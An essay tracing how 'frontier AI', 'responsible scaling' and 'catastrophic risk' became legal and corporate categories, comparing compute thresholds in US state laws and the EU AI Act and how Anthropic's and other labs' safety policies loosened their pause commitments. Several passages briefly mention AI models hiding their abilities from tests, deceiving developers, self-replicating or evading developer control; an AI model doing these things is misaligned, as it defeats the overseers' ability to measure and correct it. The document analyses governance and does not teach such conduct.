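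Some authors preferred to call development "frontier" when it aims at new and broad capabilities, whether or not anyone can show that these are dangerous. Toby Shevlane and colleagues had used a relative definition in May 2023, for models "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models" and different from them in scale, design or abilities. The disagreement matters more as time passes. A model from 2023 that could help someone make a bioweapon would still count as frontier AI in 2030 under a definition based on danger, unless society's defences had improved, but it would have stopped counting long before then under a relative one.

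Neither version was precise enough for a statute, according to the paper's appendix. A developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply, but nobody could reliably predict dangerous abilities that early. One simple option was to measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The appendix gives 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) as an example. Training on that scale would have cost nearly $100 million or more at the time.

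The appendix also describes problems with a fixed compute threshold. As algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a growing number of dangerous models will fall below the threshold. A developer could also stay under the threshold and release its model openly, and someone else could then train it further. One suggested fix was to lower the threshold over time according to a formula, but Anderljung and colleagues made no definite recommendation.

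### The Forum, the taskforce and Bletchley

Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Staff from all of them except Anthropic had co-written the paper. The White House's July document on the voluntary commitments also used "frontier".

The British government used several terms for advanced AI in one year. The man it chose to lead its Foundation Model Taskforce had recently written an article warning of "God-like AI". In September the government renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce, and it included "frontier AI" in the goals of the AI Safety Summit it held at Bletchley Park in November. The declaration that governments agreed there took the relative approach, associating particular risks with general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. It also covered some narrow systems that could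 cause harm, which Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately left out.

The summit was easier to hold because the labs, the movement and a government could all use the term "frontier AI". Each could agree that the most advanced models needed attention without accepting the others' views on AGI or human extinction, but they agreed on very little else.

### From dangerous abilities to 10^26

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the term "dual-use foundation models" and defined it in two ways. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares the two definitions. The broader one closely resembles the definition by Anderljung and colleagues, and covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The other set the scope of the reporting rules until the Department of Commerce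 could write a replacement. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market had reached 10^26 at that point. She writes that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, and that the definitions built on this figure have no strong technical basis.

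The version of California's SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 used the same threshold, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model reasonably expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained at that scale. Critics said the bill would stifle innovation, and the Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the performance test and covered only models that both exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. *Legal Considerations* explains that the performance test was meant to catch capable models that were cheap to train, whereas the cost requirement kept the bill from covering cheap models by mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill despite the changes.

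The European Union's test still includes a model's capabilities. Its AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class, and can change the threshold.

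### The state laws

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, the first of three state laws that now use nearly identical definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, reproduces the wording:

- A foundation model is one "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and also "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".
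- A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer.
- A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or has started to, using or intending to use at least that much computing power.
- A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars" in the previous calendar year.

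Only large frontier developers have to publish safety frameworks, the law's main duty. Nothing in the definition of a frontier model refers to danger.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 applied more broadly. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces successive versions, including one that would have required a "large developer" of foundation models to have a "safety and security protocol". A later revision changed these terms to "large frontier developer" and "frontier AI framework". According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation.

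New York's RAISE Act also made "frontier model" a legal category. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the act, as first passed, defined a frontier model as one that exceeded 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. It also covered distilled models, which developers make by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* puts the minimum cost for these at $5 million. The law's duties applied to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

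Amendments to New York's RAISE Act in March 2026 removed both cost floors and the reference to distilled models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they also replaced the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test. In the bill text published by the New York State Senate, the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer match California's, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. New York adds an exemption for accredited colleges and universities in the state that do academic research on AI models. According to Maldonado, Illinois' SB 315 and a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, also match California's definition.

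### One cheap model under each definition

Suppose in 2026 a start-up with $20 million in revenue distils a small model from a much larger one. It uses 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the Californian threshold, and spends $6 million on computing. The model is as capable as the best of 2025, so it can guide an amateur through part of the process of making a dangerous virus. The start-up then publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone can download, run and alter it.

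| Definition | Does the cheap model count? |
|---|---|
| Dangerous ability (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) | Yes |
| Relative position (Shevlane and colleagues, 2023) | Only if it is still close to the leading models |
| Executive Order 14110, reporting rule (2023) | No |
| SB 1047, May 2024 version | Probably, because of its performance |
| SB 1047, final version (2024) | No |
| EU AI Act | Not by compute, but the Commission could designate it |
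| RAISE Act as first passed (2025) | Yes, as a distilled model, but its maker is too small to have duties |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | No |

The model is equally dangerous in every row. If its maker were larger, the result under SB 53 would be the same, because revenue matters only for a company that has trained a frontier model, and the duties apply to its frontier models. A hospital or a criminal who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing would not become a frontier developer either.

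The state laws also have the opposite flaw: they can cover models that aren't especially capable. If a rich company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that turns out to be mediocre, the model still legally counts as a frontier model, and the company must file the required paperwork. Such cases will become more common. Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

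The United States also used a computing threshold in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of "high-performance computers", initially those above 195 million theoretical operations per second. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective. California has partly planned for its definitions going out of date. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update them. But legislators must act on that advice for it to take effect, whereas the European Commission can change its own threshold.

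### Helfrich's case against the word

Gina Helfrich, who writes on the ethics of AI, argued in 2024 that "frontier AI" is a harmful term. She objected that it is a colonial metaphor, lends prestige to the leading companies, and draws attention away from ordinary AI systems.

Schneier on Security makes a similar complaint about the metaphor. It argues that the idea of land up for grabs served as a "permission structure for imperialism and exploitation" in American history and could do the same for AI. This is plausible as a worry about how companies see themselves, especially when they collect other people's writing and pictures to train their models. But it is hard to find anything a legislator or a lab did because of the metaphor, and a statute with a threshold based on the number of computing operations would cover the same companies whatever term it used.

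The point about prestige is stronger. A regulator could have called the same models "high-risk", but it is hard to imagine the four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum choosing that term for its name. "Frontier" suggests to customers and investors that a company is ahead, so a lab can accept the label, and even the rules that come with it, with little harm to its image.

Some consumer advocates share Helfrich's concern about ordinary systems. In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, Williams and Winters (2025) list programs that already scan job applications, decide on health coverage, judge eligibility for public benefits and set rents. Their own objection is to the catch-all term "AI", which they think makes it nearly impossible to identify the harms of particular systems. They want each law to name a particular technology or harm. A law that carefully defines "frontier model"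 partly meets that demand, but it doesn't help someone refused benefits by a faulty program. Maldonado replies that other laws, such as Colorado's statute on automated decisions, deal with discrimination and surveillance, and that lawmakers should keep the two kinds of law separate. That answers the charge that the law ignores ordinary systems, but it doesn't show that politicians give those systems a fair share of their attention, which is harder to measure.

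Defenders of the term say that a narrow category spares small developers. Anderljung and colleagues wanted clear exemptions in 2023 because they expected small and academic developers to add very little to the overall risk. California's legislature likewise wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This is a good reply to the claim that the leading labs chose the word to tie up their rivals, since SB 53's requirements fall mostly on the leading labs themselves. It is much less convincing for the start-up in the example, which escapes because the law is based on the assumption that weak models and small companies go together.

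### A narrower category and a weaker remedy

Most American revisions since May 2024 narrowed what the term covers. SB 1047 lost its performance test, SB 53 stopped covering models below the compute threshold, and New York dropped distilled models. But New York also removed its $100 million floor, which widened the term to include any future model that passes 10^26 operations for less than that. There were legitimate reasons to prefer a compute number, since companies can check it before they start training and it was already in the 2023 paper's appendix. The appendix used the number as a proxy for dangerous ability, which the state laws left out of their definitions.

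As "frontier AI" became a legal category, the proposed regulation shrank more than the category did. In 2023, employees of three leading companies put their names to a paper that considered licences and said some models should never be released. The state laws mainly require large developers to publish documents and report serious incidents. The companies had never endorsed the paper, so they broke no promise. Still, by the time the term became law, using it had placed very little burden on them.

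Control of the definition did move away from the labs, which can rewrite their own policies but not the Californian statute. The law also requires the Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders could verify that a definition applies to a company. For now, a lab's own records are usually the best evidence of how much computing it used.

Campaigners tried again after the veto of SB 1047. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis. Another analysis, by a California Assembly committee, calls the bill "narrower than its predecessor" and describes its approach as light-touch. The sponsors therefore knew they were getting less than SB 1047 had offered, which makes this look more like compromise than co-optation. They may also be able to use the bill's findings later, because the legislature says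 there that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that it may then need to pass another law.

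## What "responsible scaling" promised and how the promise changed

The safety frameworks that California now requires from large developers grew out of voluntary documents called responsible scaling policies, or RSPs. Scaling means making AI systems more capable, either by using more computing power in training or by improving the algorithms. A company with an RSP promised to stop scaling if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023. In February 2026 it kept the name but replaced the promise to stop with a much narrower one.

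### METR's proposal

The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2023 METR was called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had founded. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits Christiano with much of the content and thanks Holden Karnofsky for help with the framing and language. People in the AI safety movement therefore designed and helped to word this policy for the companies.

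METR wanted each developer to state which abilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to go on. A good RSP had five components:

- **Limits:** the test results that would show it is unsafe to continue scaling
- **Protections:** the safeguards the company needs to contain catastrophic risks
- **Evaluation:** a procedure for catching early warning signs
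- **Response:** a commitment to pause if a model passes the limits and the company can't improve its protections quickly
- **Accountability:** ways for outsiders to check that the company is keeping its word, and to criticise changes to the policy

Suppose a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work of making a biological weapon. According to METR, its developer would need to prevent all users, including its own staff, from getting that help. A developer that couldn't do this should not deploy the model, even internally. The developer would also need enough security to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights. Until it had that security, it should protect the weights as well as it could and develop no more models with this ability.

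METR thought some AI abilities would require safeguards far beyond anything available. If a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so speed up the development of a model that could, an RSP might commit the company to pausing indefinitely.

METR hoped responsible scaling would appeal both to people who wanted to halt AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Each side could accept a rule that stopped development only when tests found dangerous abilities, as long as the tests were accurate. METR warned that the science of such tests was very new.

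From the start, METR also suggested an exception for competition. If careful companies slowed down and careless ones did not, RSPs could make the world more dangerous. A company might therefore continue scaling if it believed that its rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted every other way of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

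### One threshold in Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its RSP into effect on 19 September, a week before METR published its post. In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. The policy sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model at this level might provide information about bioweapons that a search engine could not find, but too unreliably to be useful.

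A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with the risk from search engines and textbooks. (Early signs that a model could replicate itself without help would also put it at ASL-3.) For bioweapons, the rule worked roughly like this:

1. Anthropic tests the model during training, at least every three months. It counts abilities that someone could add for less than 1% of the training cost, since a thief or a customer might add them.
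2. It designs the tests to raise the alarm early, with a sixfold margin of further scaling before the model would actually be dangerous.
3. If the alarm sounds, Anthropic must have security that makes theft by criminals or terrorists unlikely, and theft by a state expensive. It pauses training if this security isn't ready.
4. Before it releases the model, expert testers have to try hard to get catastrophic help out of it and fail.
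5. Before it trains an ASL-3 model at all, Anthropic has to define the tests for ASL-4.

The policy's central promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. The company expected the ASL-3 rules to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

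Anthropic said in a footnote that when it judged how much danger a model added, it would not count other companies' language models as part of the existing danger, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". But it kept the right to revise the policy, and said it might drop important commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

### The dispute of October 2023

The AI safety movement began arguing about RSPs within weeks. On 14 October Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at MIRI, defended them in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He complained that pause campaigners had no coherent policy, whereas RSPs were concrete and "basically necessary as a first step". He advised campaigners to write the condition for ending a pause into an RSP, so that a lab would stop at the right moment and know what it had to do before restarting.

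LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), an index on a forum where much of the movement debates, lists the replies and related posts, including Karnofsky's "We're Not Ready". Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, would have preferred a worldwide pause, but he thought RSPs were a good compromise with people who were less worried.

Simeon Campos, who ran a French AI safety organisation, answered with "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". He objected that RSPs were falsely reassuring and left out basic parts of risk management, such as a statement of how much risk the company would accept. *Responsible Scaling*, by IAPS, a think tank that compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, makes a similar point about the policy's threshold for autonomy. A model crossed the threshold by passing at least half of a list of tasks, and one success in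 ten attempts counted as a pass. It is difficult to say what crossing the threshold means for society. IAPS preferred limits stated as probabilities, such as a 0.01% chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have happened without AI.

The group ControlAI campaigned against the phrase "responsible scaling" itself in the run-up to the Bletchley summit. The phrase implies that scaling will continue, and it describes the company as responsible before anyone has checked. Hubinger could reasonably describe a good RSP as a kind of pause, but someone hearing the name for the first time would not guess that the policy might require a company to stop.

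METR reworded its post on 26 October because readers worried that it seemed to present RSPs as a substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause if the world could reliably achieve one. In the edited version, METR says it expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

Hubinger's defense of good RSPs depended on the stop condition being strict enough and still being in place when a model met it, and he couldn't guarantee either. Campos mostly doubted that the condition would be strict enough, but the bigger problem turned out to be that Anthropic could rewrite it.

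### What everyone else called it

The phrase spread quickly at first. By the time METR published its proposal, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and a California state senator had discussed responsible scaling in public. The British government adopted a longer version, "responsible capability scaling", and asked the labs to describe their policies under this heading before the summit. Anthropic said in its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, that it was heartened by the government's support and would like every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. It called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own policy.

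At Bletchley, Anthropic explained the need for RSPs by comparing AI models to cars. It asked people to imagine that each new model of car might sprout a dangerous new power, such as a rocket boost.

But almost no other company adopted the name. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, Microsoft a Frontier Governance Framework and xAI a Risk Management Framework. Only Anthropic's policy has "scaling" in its title, and METR itself now calls them "frontier AI safety policies".

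ControlAI and Campos disliked the name "responsible scaling" and might count it as progress that most of the industry avoided it. But "scaling" was the only word in the name for what the policy was supposed to limit. Someone could read "Frontier Safety Framework" without wondering whether the company had promised to stop building stronger models.

### How Anthropic's text changed

Anthropic rewrote its RSP in October 2024 (version 2.0), made two smaller revisions in 2025, and rewrote it again in February 2026 (version 3.0). Four more revisions followed, up to version 3.4 in July 2026.

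| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When Anthropic must stop** | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models | Whenever its safeguards can't keep risks at acceptable levels | Only for models that could automate AI research, and only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| **Money for a pause** | Plan finances to support one | Clause gone by March 2025 | No such clause |
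| **Evidence about abilities** | Specified tests, with a sixfold margin | A written case that the model is far enough from the threshold | A Risk Report, published with redactions |
| **Self-replication** | Triggers ASL-3 | Triggers further testing | No threshold of its own |
| **The next level up** | Define ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model | Clause dropped in March 2025 | No fixed list of future safeguards |

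The 2024 rewrite kept the central promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the 2026 rewrite, uses the same words. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also treats the first policy as a commitment to pause. Anthropic therefore described the policy as a commitment for more than two years, although some of its defenders say the company never bound itself.

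Anthropic loosened many of the policy's details in 2024. On its page of updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and explains that it extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. It also dropped the sixfold margin, because nobody could yet measure one with confidence. These reasons are sensible, and the same rewrite also made the policy stricter in other ways, such as adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

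The 2025 revisions came at more awkward moments. On 31 March Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests for the next level in advance, arguing that dangerous abilities don't naturally come grouped in levels. It promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, which is about when the old promise would have come due. That same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the threats in question didn't call for such protection. It may be right, but it can't expect outsiders to take its word for that when it changed the requirement just before having to meet it.

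### What replaced the promise to stop

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It put the stricter safeguards in its recommendations for the industry and said of these, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) keeps two commitments to delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or that have helped double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. This commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If instead there is strong evidence that every competitor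 at this level has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it has matched them.

A third possibility is that a careless competitor is close behind. Neither commitment applies then, although this is the situation Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the commitments don't cover. After readers asked for clarification, Version 3.1 had added that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is.

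The bioweapons threshold is also no longer tied to a promise to stop. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects to keep meeting its own recommendations for the industry, but it can't guarantee this.

In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now publishes more about its models. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets public goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and it grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. If it goes ahead with a model largely because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, it has to explain how the risks compare and what it did to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must then approve the report. Anthropic has also promised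 to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

These rules closely resemble the exception in METR's 2023 proposal, including the duty to admit the danger. But the proposal would have had a company start with a general promise to pause, which it could set aside only after trying everything else, while Anthropic now starts without that promise.

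Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic has revised its definition of "highly capable" twice since February. In July it decided that a model would not qualify if AI progress overall held steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The same definition also determines when Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay apply.

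### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the tests were much more ambiguous than it had expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were ambiguous too. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

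Governments had also moved slowly, especially the US federal government, which had come to put competitiveness and growth first. The safeguards for higher levels looked impossible for one company to achieve. The research institute RAND says a security standard meant to withstand the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. Its decision not to deserves some credit, since an easy standard would have attracted much less criticism.

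Its main argument is that if one developer pauses and the others don't, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its chance to do safety research and influence policy. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

This could well be true. A pause by one company might delay the most dangerous models by only a few months. But any lab that believes it is more careful than its rivals can use the same argument, and most labs probably believe this. If they all act on it, none will stop. The argument also doesn't explain the timing, since Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

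The difficulty of building the higher safeguards is a weaker reason for changing the promise, because a promise to stop when safeguards aren't ready matters most when they are very hard to build. In 2023, METR had anticipated that some safeguards might be out of reach for years, and proposed an indefinite pause in that case.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the next threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy. Someone who distrusts Anthropic would conclude from these dates that the company kept its promise only while doing so was easy. Anthropic's own account is compatible with much of this, because it says it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. The two sides disagree about whether it was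 honest to revise a promise the company no longer expected to keep, or whether the promise existed to stop it from making exactly that revision under pressure.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI had already made allowances for competition. Under its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, it scored a model's risks from low to critical after accounting for safeguards. It could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below, and only those that scored "high" or below could "be developed further", so a critical score was supposed to stop development.

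Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, call this commitment "effectively toothless". OpenAI had added that the rule "should not preclude safety-enhancing development", and had allowed itself to continue if it could reasonably assure itself that doing so was safe. It had also said earlier that its main method of aligning models was to train them on people's ratings of their answers. Labs also use this method to make chatbots more useful, so it is hard to tell what training the rule would have prohibited.

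In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the scores with two capability thresholds. It will not deploy a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". For a model with "Critical" capability, it requires safeguards during development too. OpenAI itself judges whether the risks are sufficiently small.

The new version also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. This is stricter in one respect than what Anthropic did ten months later, because OpenAI can use its clause only after a rival has acted, whereas Anthropic gave up its general promise in anticipation.

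Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. Under the February 2025 version of its policy, DeepMind would make a model that had reached one of these levels generally available only after a "corporate governance body" had approved the safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. Collman and colleagues criticized DeepMind for treating automated AI research only as something outsiders might misuse, when DeepMind's own use of it could cause a disaster. Version 3.0, which METR compared with the other companies' policies in December 2025, puts AI research in a separate category and adds harmful manipulation to the list of dangers. The February version already had an exploratory section on models that deceive their developers. The policies have therefore improved in some ways since 2023,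 at least in the range of dangers they cover.

Meta has one of the plainest stop conditions. It says "we will stop development" if a model reaches Meta's critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk. But the threshold depends on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that only matched what rivals had already released might never reach it.

OpenAI's baseline for its High threshold in biology is the tools available in 2021, and DeepMind's baseline for a similar threshold is a world without generative AI. Like Anthropic in 2023, both left recent models out of the comparison, so a careless rival's model couldn't make their own look harmless. OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun to take rivals into account at a later stage, when they decide what to do about a model they have already found to be dangerous.

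METR counted eight of the twelve policies as having conditions for halting development and nine as having conditions for halting deployment. Amazon's and xAI's policies had conditions only for halting deployment. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the count includes a pledge that Anthropic withdrew two months later.

### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman and colleagues wrote for a series published by MIRI but speak only for themselves. In early 2025 they reviewed five companies' policies, concentrating on Anthropic's and DeepMind's, which they considered the strongest. Their main objection concerns dangers that nobody has thought to test for, so it would apply even if every company kept every promise.

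One critique of these policies compares a lab to someone walking through a minefield. The policies tell the lab to avoid the mines it can detect, and a few also encourage it to build better detectors, but none allows for mines it can't yet detect. Engineers in older industries assume they have missed something. Nuclear engineers, for example, design plants to survive several unexpected failures at once.

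Tests are part of this problem. If a model fails to make a virus in a test, the testers may not have asked in the right way, or the model may have hidden its ability. A test can therefore establish a minimum for how dangerous a model is, but not a maximum. Collman and colleagues make this point by adding missing qualifiers to the companies' sentences. For example, they would add "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that its ASL-2 standard "is appropriate for all of our current models".

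They found a clearer case in Anthropic's treatment of persuasion. The company said it did not understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. That is hard to reconcile with its promise, elsewhere in the same policy, to make a compelling case that it had left no substantial threat unexamined.

Collman and colleagues propose that a company publish its estimate of the total risk it is creating, including the risk from unknown dangers, along with the amount of risk it is willing to accept, and stop if the estimate is higher. They point out that NASA publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. Engineers have long experience with rockets and none with superintelligent machines, so a figure for AI might be little more than a guess. Collman and colleagues accept this, but want the figure published anyway so that other people can criticize it. They also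 think that honest figures would be alarming, and that this is partly why the labs don't publish any.

Numbers can mislead too, and a lab under commercial pressure could produce reassuring ones. But Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in 2026 support much of the diagnosis. It had written thresholds as though tests could show when a model crossed them, then found that the tests often couldn't. Campos had made a related complaint within weeks of the first policy. Anthropic's critics thought that a company that can't measure the danger should be readier to stop, but Anthropic decided that it couldn't keep a promise to stop that depended on such measurements.

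### What the promise cost, and who could enforce it

The first RSP did affect what Anthropic built. The company says the ASL-3 standard pushed it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers (programs that block dangerous questions and answers), and that some other companies have since deployed similar ones. This is evidence that the policy wasn't only for show, and it resembles the Trojan horse story that bankers told about the Equator Principles. But by Anthropic's own account, the safeguards came "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", and its list of the policy's successes doesn't include halting a training run.

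Anthropic also controlled the wording throughout. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic publishes every version with a record of changes, which METR had asked for, so readers can see what the company removed. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published framework, but the developer writes that framework. If it weakens the policy, it has to follow only the weaker version.

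The AI safety movement does not seem to have ignored any of this. Its members criticized the first RSP within a month, and Collman and colleagues noticed when Anthropic removed its promise to plan for a pause. Anthropic therefore does not meet Trumpy's conditions for having co-opted the movement.

The change in meaning is easier to establish for "responsible scaling" than for "frontier AI", because METR wrote down what a responsible scaling policy had to contain. One of the five components was a commitment to pause if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards. Anthropic still calls its current policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, but the policy has a version of that commitment only for one kind of model in two situations.

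## What counts as "catastrophic risk" and what was left out

A company that promises to guard against catastrophic risk has to decide how much harm counts as a catastrophe. In May 2023 the heads of three leading labs warned that AI might cause human extinction. Three years later OpenAI had one definition of severe harm that started at thousands of deaths and another, for regulators, at just over 50. Both thresholds include many more events than extinction alone would. But most of the newer definitions cover only deaths, injuries and financial losses, so they leave out some of what the AI safety movement fears most.

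### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and executives from Microsoft and Google among the signatories, but Meta's leaders had not signed.

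DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement had a preamble more than twice as long, which explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks. The lab chiefs signed the same statement as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. They could all sign because it contains no remedy. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that reducing the risk would require global action, but signing didn't oblige a company to do anything.

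"Extinction" is also a poor basis for a rule, because testers can't reproduce it in a laboratory and courts couldn't hear a case after it happened. Anyone who wanted to act on the statement had to decide which smaller, earlier events to watch for.

### From extinction to numbers

OpenAI first defined catastrophic risk in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The term covered any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill "many individuals". This included existential risk but was not limited to it.

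OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) switched to the term "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The new footnote doesn't mention existential risk. The omission matters for an existential risk that kills nobody, such as a permanent loss of human control over the future, but not for extinction, which would kill far more than thousands of people.

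Anthropic doesn't give a number for how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the worst harm that advanced AI might do, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning, and deals with statutory definitions such as California's in separate documents. It comes closest to specifying a size in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which concerns attacks at least as bad as COVID-19.

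California's SB 53 is much more specific. A catastrophic risk there is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
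- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Since the March 2026 amendments, it has followed California's definition.

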